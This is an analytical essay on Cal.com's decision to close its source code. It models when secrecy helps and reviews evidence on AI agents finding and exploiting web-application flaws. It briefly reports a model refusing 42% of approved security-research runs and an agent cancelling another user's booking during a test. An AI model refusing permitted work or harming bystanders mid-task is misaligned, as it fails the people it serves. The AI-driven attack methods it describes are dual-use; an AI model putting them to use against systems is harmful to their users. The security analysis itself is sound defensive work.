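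Adam Shostack, a security specialist, liked Swire's article but had doubts about applying it. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), he wrote that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. He also thought attackers needed only sufficient information, not all of it. Swire replied that, to the extent this was right, there was less reason for secrecy. For Cal.com, this means hiding some information does little good if the rest is enough to find one serious flaw.

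### A criterion for closing the code

A simple calculation, which neither Anderson nor Swire gives, illustrates how these considerations combine. Suppose a unit of effort finds one flaw without the source code and s flaws with it. Let Di be the effort of the company's own defenders, Do the effort of outside defenders, and A the effort of attackers. After the company closes the code, a share q of the outside defenders' effort continues, without the source.

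While the code is open, defenders find s(Di + Do) flaws and attackers find sA. The ratio of defenders' finds to attackers' finds is

(Di + Do)/A

and s has cancelled, as in Anderson's argument. After the closure, the company's staff still have the source and everyone else works without it, so the ratio becomes

(s·Di + q·Do)/A

Closing improves the ratio only if s·Di + q·Do is greater than Di + Do, which rearranges to

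**(s − 1)·Di > (1 − q)·Do**

The left side is the advantage the company's staff gain from being the only people with the source code, and the right side is the outside help the company loses.

Take Di = 100, Do = 50 and q = 0.5, so that half of the outside effort stops. The right side is 25. If s is 1.2, the left side is 20 and closing makes things worse. If s is 1.4, the left side is 40 and closing helps. With A = 100, the numbers are:

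| s | Ratio with open code | Ratio with closed code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.65 |

The break-even value of s is 1 + (1 − q)·Do/Di, or 1.25 in this example. It rises to 1.5 if all the outside defenders leave. If a project's outside defenders do twice as much work as its staff, the break-even value is 2 when half of the outside work stops and 3 when all of it stops. A company with no outside defenders gains from closing its code whenever s is above 1. So even a modest source advantage, well below the 5 to 10 that Ahmad suggested, could justify closing the code at a company that does most of its own security work. The true values of s and q still have to be measured.

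By this criterion, closing the code can do harm if a company treats secrecy as a substitute for looking for bugs. Suppose s is 1.4 and Cal.com cuts its own effort from 100 to 80 after closing. The ratio then falls from 1.50 with open code to 1.37. At that level of effort, closing helps only if s is above about 1.56.

The calculation assumes that s is the same for attackers and defenders, but closing the code works better than the formula predicts if attackers gain more from the source than defenders do. It also holds the attackers' effort fixed, although some of them might move on to easier targets. A flaw that Cal.com fixes in an hour counts the same as one it leaves for a month. The calculation also weights all flaws equally, although one missed flaw that exposes every customer's calendar could do more harm than fifty minor ones.

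It also counts only the safety of the company's own service. People who self-host the open version may lose reviewers and fixes, and that loss does not fall on the company. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire warns that the amount of disclosure that suits a software maker can be far from what is best for everyone. Closing the code could pass this test for Cal.com and still leave Cal.diy's users worse off.

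## How well AI finds flaws by reading code

There is much better evidence than the founders gave for premise 2, that AI has made it cheap to find flaws in code anyone can read. They gave one example, and Pumfleet got part of it wrong. However, most published results concern operating systems and browsers, and booking applications tend to have different flaws.

### How an agent audits code

An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs tools, such as a debugger, and uses each result to decide what to do next. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents on kernels (the cores of operating systems), drivers, device firmware and web applications, and found that the same workflow suited them all. The agent first learns how the program fits together and where outside data enters it. It then chooses which parts and which kinds of flaw to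 look at, identifies a possible flaw in a particular piece of code, and tests for it, usually on a running copy of the program. If the test doesn't confirm the flaw, the agent drops the idea or gathers more evidence.

With the January booking flaw, for example, an agent would trace the booking number from the incoming request to the code that loads the record. If it saw no ownership check along the way, it would try the request on its own copy of the application with two test users. If the application refused the request, the check would probably be somewhere else in the code.

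Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a simple version of this method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw. A file of constants would get a 1, and a file that handled logins might get a 5. The researchers then gave each agent a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, so that hundreds of agents would not report the same flaw. A final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

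Before AI could read code for flaws, the main automatic method was fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't take into account what the code is for. Bajaj and colleagues found a good example of the kind of flaw this misses in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment, the code was supposed to reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the line below reused the block when it was too small. Apple shipped that mistake from September 2023 until March 2026. Anyone who compared the two lines would have seen the problem, which fits Pumfleet's remark that people lack the patience to check everything.

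### Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, a free operating system known mainly for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and was in the code that tracks which parts of a network transmission have arrived. It combined two mistakes that normally did no harm, and it let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

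These figures don't fit well with Richelsen's claim that a teenager could hack an open-source project in 15 minutes with $100 of credit. At $20 a run, $100 buys five runs. If 1,000 runs find 40 flaws, at most one per run, five runs have about an 18% chance of finding any. Cal.com's code is probably much easier to break than OpenBSD's, which experts have audited for decades, so $100 may find more there. But a thorough search of a large codebase seems to cost thousands of dollars. That is still cheap for a criminal group and for Cal.com, since $20,000 would be about 0.2% of the company's annual revenue as estimated by Sacra.

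Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. The researchers thought the flaw would be hard to exploit.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many crashes and took full control of a program ten times, which Opus 4.6 never did. In a separate test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. The newer model was better at finding flaws, but it improved more at exploiting them.

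Anthropic sells these models, and outsiders could check few of its claims in April because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so it can later prove it had them. It also hired security contractors to review 198 reports, and they gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model.

### Pumfleet's BSD example

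Pumfleet wrote that AI had found "a 27-year-old vulnerability in the BSD kernel" and "generated working exploits in a matter of hours". He treated two flaws in two different operating systems as one.

The 27-year-old flaw is in OpenBSD, and Carlini and colleagues describe it only as a way to crash a machine. The exploit that appeared after several hours was for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's software for sharing files over a network. The exploit gave an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of the server. OpenBSD and FreeBSD share ancestors but are separate projects with separate kernels, so there is no single "BSD kernel". The Linux news site It's FOSS suspected a mix-up when it reported the closure.

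Crashing a machine is an exploit in the broad sense, and Anthropic's agents were supposed to include a demonstration with each flaw they reported. But Pumfleet was writing about the risk to customer data, and a crash does not let anyone read that data.

The mistake barely weakens premise 2, because the FreeBSD result is real and more alarming than a crash. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit without human help after the first request. The case was unusually easy, however, because the defences that normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that code. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no exploit that worked remotely, although the model did write some that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

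An independent security firm had also shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with some human guidance. This result is more relevant to Cal.com's decision in April, because the public could already buy access to Opus.

### Firefox and Codex Security

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) reports that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla's count is better evidence than Anthropic's own because Mozilla had to fix what the AI found.

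Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw, not that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check whether an attack would work. Firefox also runs each site in a restricted process, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

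Mozilla had tried AI audits with models such as GPT-4, but got too many false reports to use them widely. The results improved once agents could write and run a test for each suspected bug. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Outsiders had reported 41 of those 423. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Fixing flaws has not become easier as quickly as finding them has. An owner who scans code has to check each report, write a fix, test it and release it, which gives some support to Pumfleet's complaint about having to become a cybersecurity company.

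Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. If Mozilla is right, Anderson's worst case for open code, a practically endless supply of rare flaws, is less likely to apply to Firefox. In its logs, Mozilla also saw agents repeatedly try an attack that an earlier design change had blocked. But Mozilla had not found all of Firefox's old bugs at the time, and few companies can assign 100 people to the problem.

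OpenAI has a similar tool, Codex Security, which scans customers' code and suggests fixes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported that the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded code changes) in 30 days of beta testing. The scans produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or about one critical finding per 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding per 114.

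These numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the share of findings that customers confirmed. It said false positives fell by more than half during the beta but did not give the rate before or after. The individual examples are more useful because some resemble Cal.com's flaws. The tool found a way around two-factor login in Gogs, a web application for hosting code. In OpenAI's own systems, it found a critical authentication flaw that broke the separation between customers.

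### Why a booking application is different

Most kernels and browsers are largely C or C++ code, and programmers using those languages must manage memory themselves. A small mistake can let an attacker overwrite memory and take control of the program. Cal.com's product is written in TypeScript, which manages memory automatically, so this kind of flaw should be rare in its own code. Its serious flaws are more likely to be errors in permissions and logic, like those of January 2026.

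Such errors are harder to confirm than memory errors. AddressSanitizer, a testing tool for C programs, stops a program when it misuses memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. But a booking server that shows someone a stranger's appointment doesn't crash, and its reply looks like any other. To recognise the flaw, the agent has to know who is supposed to see that appointment.

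They are also much easier to exploit, as Cal.com's sign-up flaw showed. Mythos Preview stood out most for its ability to turn memory errors into working attacks. That ability therefore matters less for an application like Cal.com, which may be in enough danger from an older model that can spot a missing check.

Automatic tools used to be poor at finding missing checks because someone had to write rules for each application. Bajaj and colleagues think AI agents are well suited to the job because they can work out what an application is meant to do and design their own tests. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found many logic flaws in web applications, including several that let people without an account make themselves administrators. They did not name the applications because nobody had fixed the flaws yet.

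Bajaj and colleagues audited about 25 web applications with agents running GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, general-purpose models without the security abilities of Mythos. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, about eight per application, and tested each one on a local copy. A second set of agents kept only those that a remote attacker could control, which left about half. The researchers then checked that half by hand.

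Bajaj and colleagues found several critical vulnerabilities but also many false positives, even though the AI agents had tested everything. In one false positive, an automated process could expose cloud passwords, but only a developer who already had access to the company's code could start it. In another, an agent reported that connecting an outside application would let one user see another's data, but both users were already allowed to see the same data. Bajaj and colleagues don't say how many reports were correct, so we can't calculate a cost per real flaw to compare with the OpenBSD figure.

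*MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 13 Android applications and their servers, and its results support the view that flaws in this kind of software are specific to each product. It used 495 automatic checks to detect when an attack had succeeded. All 124 successful runs broke a rule particular to the application. In Home Assistant, for example, the server can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, and an agent found that any other app on the phone could fake the phone's location. General checks for crashes and leaked secrets, which ran only when the attacker controlled an app on the phone, caught nothing.

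The same experiment bears on Pumfleet's complaint that security scanners disagree. Three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, some of which had access to the source code. Four of the 19 vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues could identify were found by all five agents. An owner who scans first will therefore probably remove many of the flaws that an attacker's agent would find soonest. But the overlap was far from complete, so using more than one model is worthwhile.

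The January discoveries and Strix's reports show that AI tools had also found flaws in Cal.com's product before the closure. Premise 2 was therefore true of that product by April, even without Mythos. It remains uncertain how many serious flaws AI tools would find in it for a given amount of money.

### Newer models and downloadable ones

The models have improved since April. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the research group Epoch AI's general capability index. That index does not measure skill at finding vulnerabilities, and Fable's safeguards limit some security work. Safeguards can hinder even testers who have special permission. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42% of its runs, although Anthropic had approved the account for security research.

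Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. At Web Summit, Pumfleet said he feared that a Chinese company would release an open-weight model as capable as Mythos.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter average lag of four months for general capability, based on an analysis in May.

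The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, one of AISI's tests had 70 tasks, including vulnerability research and attacks on web applications. On those tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February.

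Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of six to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent in October or early November. One appeared at roughly that time. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model, available for download since November, had matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. Pumfleet's fear about access was justified, although breaking into a network is a different task from auditing source code.

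His prediction that anyone with such a model could attack almost any system is more doubtful. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 was already as capable as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. By 30 October, when he published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) was less comfortable with that argument. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that month, some in the code-hosting platform GitLab, had become known as "Black October". Lambert still mostly held his earlier view, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Many of the disclosures also came with fixes in progress, so they partly reflected defenders' work.

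Companies with early access to restricted models get several months to find and fix flaws before criminals can download a similar model. Cal.com did not have that advantage. Once an equivalent model is public, Cal.com can run it on its private code as often as it can afford to, and anyone else can run it on Cal.diy.

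## What closing the code hides from an attacker

Attackers can now use better AI models than they could in April, but they no longer have Cal.com's current server code. According to premise 4, this loss matters. Whether it does depends on how much of a hosted web application the provider can keep secret.

### What outsiders can still see

A hosted web application runs partly in the visitor's browser and partly on the provider's servers. The provider has to send the browser part to everyone who opens the page. When a patient visits a clinic's booking page, for example, the browser downloads JavaScript that draws the calendar, checks that the form is complete and requests free times from the server. Saffron points out in Discourse that attackers could always inspect this code and that AI makes this much easier. Build tools usually shorten the names in the code and remove its formatting, which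 probably hinders human readers more than it hinders language models.

Browser code sometimes contains things that should have stayed on the server. OffSeq, a threat-intelligence firm, summarises research that scanned public browser code and found more than 400 exposed secrets, such as API keys, along with access-control flaws.

The API is also public, because customers write their own programs to use it. The security firm Snyk (2026) audited an add-on that lets AI agents use Cal.com and listed the public addresses for event types, free slots and bookings in its findings. Error messages can also reveal which services an app uses. A blogger who writes as uukelele was trying to sign up for a newly launched app when an error message showed that it ran on a service named Convex. The blogger had never heard of Convex, looked it up, and then examined the app's requests to it.

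An outsider with a free account can watch how the application behaves. *Will Cybercriminals Use Mythos-Class Models Against Black-Box Web Applications?*, an article by the security vendor Transmit Security, lists what an outsider can learn this way, including how account recovery works, what each type of user is allowed to do, and how long the application takes to respond.

Closing the code hides the server's side of all this:

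| What an outsider sees | What only a reader of the server code sees |
|---|---|
| A request and its reply | The permission checks the server makes before replying |
| API addresses that the browser uses or the documentation lists | Addresses that neither one mentions |
| The details in a reply | The data model, including details the server never sends |
| A reminder email | The background job that sent it, and when that job runs |
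| An error | Why the request failed, and what would have succeeded |

The data model defines what the application stores and how the records are connected. It might show that a booking can belong to a team as well as a person. A tester would then ask whether someone who has left the team can still open the booking.

Transmit Security expects criminals to attack applications even when they can't see the code, but still calls not having it "a serious handicap". When an agent without the code gets an odd reply, it has to guess whether it has found a flaw or the product simply works that way, and finding out takes time.

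### A missing ownership check, seen from both sides

Suppose this function on the server fetches a booking:

```
function getBooking(request):
    booking = database.findBooking(request.bookingId)
    return booking
```

The server identifies the logged-in user, but the function never uses that information. A correct version would check that the logged-in user owns the booking before returning anything.

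An agent with the source can find the flaw by listing every function that loads a booking and looking for the ownership check in each. If the functions that move, edit and cancel bookings all have the check and another doesn't, that function may be flawed, but the agent still has to make sure that no earlier step does the checking. The agent can also tell when it has gone through all the code. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes AI workflows that read code in this way. They had led to more than 80 reported vulnerabilities, many of which let one user log in as another or read another's private data. One exposed personal information in the shopping carts of an online store.

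An outsider can run the two-account test, requesting Anna's booking by its identifier while logged in as Ben. An error probably means the check exists, at least for that kind of request.

The outsider then has to repeat the test across the application. Suppose there are 200 known API addresses, four kinds of request (read, create, change and delete) and five kinds of user. Testing each kind of user on records belonging to each kind takes 200 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 20,000 requests, or about five and a half hours at one per second. Few people would do that by hand, but an agent can. The tester would need all five kinds of account, some of which may cost money, and the provider might notice the traffic. Still, closing the code offers little protection when a known address simply lacks a check.

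Several cases from 2026 support this. *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* (BobDaHacker, 2026) describes a flaw in tl;dv, a hosted service that records video meetings. The service gave every logged-in user a token for its database, which then returned everyone's meetings, 181,874 in all. At any time, about 1,000 of them were live calls that a stranger could join. BobDaHacker needed only an ordinary account to find the flaw. The company still had not fixed it six months after the report, so outsiders may find a flaw in a hosted service long before the owner fixes it.

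AI agents can find such flaws too. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) reports that an agent built by two bug-bounty hunters found 126 bugs in five months. Bug-bounty hunters are outsiders whom companies pay for reporting flaws, and they usually work without source code. One of the bugs was in an API that leaked the data of all Western Union's customers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an experiment by the security firm Aikido, in which an agent running Opus 4.6 got around a seven-day booking limit on a test site for gym sessions in nine of ten runs. In two runs it cancelled another member's booking.

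Closed scheduling products have this kind of flaw too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-94510* (2026) describes a critical one in Microsoft Bookings that let an attacker gain extra privileges by changing an identifier in a request. Secrecy did not prevent the flaw, but the case doesn't show whether it delayed the flaw's discovery.

### Flaws an outsider would probably miss

The two-account test works when the tester knows the address, can create the right conditions and gets an informative reply. If any of these is missing, the source code is much more useful.

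Some API addresses never appear on screen. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found 15 API addresses in an appointment-scheduling application where callers' identities were not properly checked. Attackers could exploit most of these flaws only by calling the API directly, so a tester who just clicked through the product would have missed them. Documentation would reveal such addresses, but companies don't usually document those meant for internal use.

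Other flaws appear only under unusual conditions. In *Booking Calendar Unauthenticated Customer Data Exposure via a Timeline Booking Hash*, CryptoCat explains one in a booking plugin for websites. The plugin showed a public timeline without the pop-ups that contained customers' details. A visitor who added the code from their own booking to the request got the pop-ups back, including other customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. A filter was meant to limit the results to the booking's owner, but it never ran. Someone reading the source can see that the booking code turns the pop-ups on and that the filter never runs. Without the source, an attacker has to think of using a code from one feature in a request to another.

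An attack may also have no visible effect at first. OSV's *CVE-2026-16624* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, describes such a case in Cal.com's public code. It concerns webhooks, which are automatic messages that a service sends to an address the user chooses when something happens, such as a new booking. Any logged-in user could attach a webhook to someone else's team by supplying that team's identifier. The server would then send the attacker the team's booking data, including email addresses and sometimes video-call passwords. A black-box tester who tried this would at first learn only that the server had created a webhook, because no data would arrive until someone made a booking. Someone reading the source could see straight away that the check on the team identifier was missing.

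The source advantage, s, therefore probably varies a lot between flaws, even within one class. It may be close to 1 for a simple missing check at a documented address, and very high for a flaw like the one in the plugin. A company that closes its code mostly hides the flaws that are harder to find, which its own staff are also more likely to miss unless they search the code for them.

### The objection about compiled programs

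Many critics say that closing the code is pointless because AI can read programs without their source. Saffron writes that AI systems work "against compiled binaries and black-box APIs". Joe Beach, a reader commenting on the FOSS Force article, thought advances in AI decompilation would soon make all software open source for practical purposes.

Compiling turns source code into machine instructions and discards most of the names and comments. A decompiler roughly reverses this. Experts used to need a long time to make sense of the result, but AI models can now do much of that work. Beach has a good point about software that its maker ships to users, such as a desktop program or a router's firmware, because anyone with a copy has the whole program, including its security checks.

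Cal.com runs its hosted service on its own servers and doesn't distribute the server program. When a user requests someone else's booking, that program checks whether to show it and returns only the result, so an attacker has no copy of the program to decompile. The browser does receive some code, but that code was readable before AI and doesn't contain the server's checks.

Only the other half of Saffron's claim, that AI can find flaws through an API, applies to Cal.com. The cases above show that this is true, but it doesn't make closing the code useless, because attackers may still find fewer flaws without the code than with it.

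The objection does apply to companies that close their source but let customers run the product themselves, because those customers each have a copy of the server program.

### What Gecko Security found

Gecko Security's January 2026 findings are the best-documented case of an AI tool finding serious flaws in Cal.com. A sign-up flaw let an attacker take over any account, "including admin accounts and paid users", according to Gecko, as quoted by Underhill. Booking flaws exposed attendees' names and email addresses, meeting details and other organisations' past bookings.

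Gecko almost certainly used the source. In its launch notice at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Gecko describes a scanner that works on code and invites readers to try it on any open-source repository. The scanner had already found more than 30 publicly registered vulnerabilities in projects such as Ollama, a program for running AI models. Gecko's explanation of the sign-up flaw also describes which records the server searched and what it then overwrote in the database. Without the source, an outsider could have seen that a password had changed, but not those steps.

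Underhill gives the fixed version, 6.0.8, but not how long Cal.com took to produce it. He tells readers to make sure that "Cal.com Cloud" is running that version. This helps only people who host the software themselves, since customers of the hosted service can't install anything. Cal.com says it patched the hosted service as soon as it discovered the separate account-takeover flaw, which it fixed in version 6.0.7, and saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the weakness as client-side enforcement of server-side security, which means that the server relied on the user's browser to enforce its rules. Testers without the source code routinely look for this weakness by changing what the browser sends.

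The sign-up flaw would have been much harder to find from outside, so closing the code could have delayed an attacker a lot. A tester would have needed an organisation account, an invitation link and a test user who belonged to a different organisation. They would also have had to try signing up with that user's address, even though the ordinary sign-up page might reject an address already in use.

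Sharma (2026), in *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse*, notes that the code was public and that an AI security firm, not the community, found the flaws first. This supports the founders' argument that volunteers had not made the code safe and that a criminal with a similar tool could have found the same flaws. But the firm, Gecko, was an outside defender that could scan the code only because it was public, and it gave Cal.com the chance to fix the flaws. If the code had been private, the sign-up flaw might have remained until Cal.com's own staff or a patient attacker found it.

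Sharma also writes that Cal.com's fixes for the Gecko findings are closed. That is wrong for the original fixes, since OSV lists 6.0.8 among the public versions. Any later changes to that code are private.

### The code that is still public

Cal.com cannot make five years of published code secret again. According to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, the repository dates from March 2021 and had 12,609 forks, or copies controlled by other people, on the day after the closure. Most of the forks are probably out of date, but an attacker needs only one recent copy. A fork from just before the split would still contain the team and organisation features that Cal.com removed from Cal.diy.

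An attacker can use the old code to decide what to try on the hosted service. An AI agent scans Cal.diy or a fork on the attacker's own machine, tests possible flaws there and records the exact request that triggers each one. The attacker then sends those requests to Cal.com. Checking whether a flaw still exists may take only a few requests, while searching for flaws without the code might take thousands and set off alarms.

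People have kept finding flaws in the public code since the closure. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9349* (2026) describes an information leak from the page that shows a single booking, in versions up to 4.9.4. GCVE adds that Cal.com did not respond to early notice of the flaw and that a working exploit is public. OSV's *CVE-2026-63768* covers a less serious flaw in Cal.diy 6.2.0 and earlier, which lets an attacker build a link that starts at a trusted site and sends the visitor to a malicious one. Neither record establishes that the hosted service has the flaw it describes, but an attacker could test the service for it.

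Closing the code also does nothing about flaws in the open-source components that Cal.com uses. In December 2025, a flaw in the web framework Next.js let people without an account run code on a server. OSV's *CVE-2025-71389* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10 for Cal.com. In its advisory, *Cal.com affected by CVE-2025-55182 and CVE-2025-66478* (2025), the company told self-hosters to upgrade as soon as possible. An attacker who knew that Cal.com used Next.js could exploit the flaw without seeing Cal.com's source. Williams mentions three more open components, axios, handlebars and fast-xml-parser, that needed security updates while Cal.com ran the public and private repositories side by side.

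Private code can leak, too. Cal.com's engineers and the enterprise customers it has invited have copies. Williams counts 62 automated workflows in the private repository, which do jobs such as testing, and a stolen credential for one of them could expose the code. A flaw like the one in Next.js could also let an intruder copy the program from the server, which would make decompilation useful. Saffron calls obscurity "brittle" for reasons like these. An attacker could scan a stolen copy for months without Cal.com knowing, though closing the code would still have some value because the copy would gradually go out of date.

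### How much the rewrites could restore

Pumfleet's answer to the problem of the old code is that Cal.com has rewritten core systems in the production version. The value of those rewrites depends on how many of the service's flaws an attacker can still find in public code. Call that share f. If the attackers would find N flaws with the full source, then after the closure they find fN flaws in the public code and (1 − f)N/s by testing the service from outside. Closing the code therefore cuts their finds by

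(1 − f)(1 − 1/s)

For a source advantage of 3, the results are:

| Share of flaws still findable in public code (f) | Cut in flaws found by attackers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 13% |

The calculation ignores the cost of checking each flaw on the live service, which is small. It also treats all flaws as equally serious.

The founders' argument works only if f is low, and Cal.com's own statements offer support for both a high and a low value. Cal.diy's front page describes the project as a fork of Cal.com with the enterprise and commercial code removed, and engineers copied fixes between the two repositories. Both facts suggest that the core was much the same at the time of the split. But because f counts flaws rather than lines of code, it could be low for access-control flaws even if most of the remaining code is identical, if Cal.com really did replace the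 code that checks who users are and what they may see. Rewriting can also introduce new flaws, although attackers could not find those in the old code.

The share should fall over time as Cal.com fixes old flaws and writes new code. Even if closing the code achieves little in the first month, it may therefore achieve more after two years. That doesn't fit well with the founders' hope that the closure will be temporary.

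In the earlier example, closing the code broke even at a source advantage of 1.25. There, a true source advantage (s) of 3 would be enough only if f, the share of flaws in the production code that also appear in Cal.diy, were below 70%. Cal.com could estimate f by running the same AI scan on both codebases and comparing the results.

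## How much the source code helps an AI attacker: the measurements

The ideal way to measure the source advantage, s, would be to run the same agent twice, with the same budget, on a web application that no AI model has seen, once with the server code and once without it. Nobody seems to have published exactly that test. The closest comparisons come mostly from companies that sell security testing, and in nearly all of them s is well below the 5 to 10 that Cal.com quoted when it closed its code.

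### The figure on Cal.com's own blog

The day before the closure, Ahmad wrote in a Cal.com blog post, *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, that access to source code raised detection by "approximately 20%" compared with black-box testing. He used the public XBOW suite, 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications from the security firm XBOW. Each application hides a secret string called a flag, and an agent passes only if it breaks in and retrieves the flag.

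Ahmad does not say whether he means 20% more flaws or 20 percentage points more. If he means 20% more flaws, s is 1.2, but if he means percentage points, s depends on the starting rate. A rise from 60% to 80% would make it 1.33, and a rise from 40% to 60% would make it 1.5. He also does not say which model he used or how many runs he made.

Neither reading fits Ahmad's remark, quoted by Cal.com, that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit". A gain of 20 points would give an s of 5 only if Hex's agent had solved 5% of the tasks without the source, which is very unlikely. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) gave the same suite to Codex, an ordinary coding agent with no special security tools. Using GPT-5, a model from August 2025, it solved 67.3% of the tasks without the source. Ahmad may have meant that attacks are faster with the source,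 but his post gives no times.

His post also reports that Hex's agents found about 2,000 vulnerabilities at 28 companies over 90 days, nearly half of them critical or high severity. The largest group he lists, with 177 findings, let users reach other people's data by changing an identifier, as in Cal.com's January booking flaw. He does not separate the tests that used source code from those that did not, so these figures don't show how much source code helps an attacker. He also warns that "being closed source doesn't make you safe by default", because a determined attacker with enough computing power can still find a way in. He advises both open-source and closed-source companies to test continuously.

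The XBOW suite has a further limitation. If an agent solves a share b of the tasks without the source, s cannot be higher than 1/b, because no agent can solve more than all of them. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with three successive OpenAI models:

| Model | Solved without source | Highest s the suite could show |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 1.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 1.08 |

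With GPT-5.5, the agent solved all 15 tasks that involved changing an identifier to reach someone else's data, in both passes through the suite. An agent that already solves every such task cannot show Hex's 20% gain on them. The suite is therefore a poor guide to flaws that are hard to find, the ones most likely to remain in a service after several rounds of scanning.

Having the source can help on a few of its tasks. pwnkit's *White-box Mode*, the documentation of a small testing tool, describes one that could be broken into using login details written into the code. The tool's agent failed without the source and succeeded in 11 turns with it. The agent failed another task with or without the source.

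### Reading the code and probing the site

XBOW also has an internal benchmark of real open-source applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) used it to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. An agent could take up to 80 actions per case, such as running a script, and passed only if it demonstrated a working attack. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when neither model had the source code, and 55% fewer when both did.

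It is easy to misread those percentages as the benefit of having the source, but each one compares two models. They show that Mythos Preview improved more at attacking with the code than without it. That does not mean s went up. In April, XBOW (2026) had put Opus 4.6's miss rate at 18%. Suppose that was the rate without source, and that Opus 4.6 missed 10% with source, a figure made up for this example. The two reductions then give:

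| Model | Missed without source | Missed with source | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Mythos Preview | 10.4% | 4.5% | 1.07 |

In this example, s falls slightly because both models already find most of the flaws. But access to the source now prevents 57% of the misses, up from 44%. An owner trying to find every flaw cares about misses, so the source can become more useful to the owner even while s stays close to 1.

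Ziegler also tested agents without the live site or without the source code. Losing the live site hurt results more than losing the source, and agents did best with both. This is surprising, because an agent could find every flaw in the benchmark from the code alone. One likely reason is that reading code produces many false suspicions, which an agent can test and rule out on a running site. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, asked six general-purpose models to judge individual functions, and the models called between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones vulnerable.

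Closing the code leaves attackers with the live site, which was the more useful kind of access in Ziegler's test. Before the closure they also had the code, so they could find a lead in it, see how the live site responded, and adjust the attack. Agents did best with both, so s is above 1 on this benchmark, though probably not by much for the newest models. XBOW sells tests of live sites, so it benefits from the finding that live access matters more.

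### An ordinary account on someone else's server

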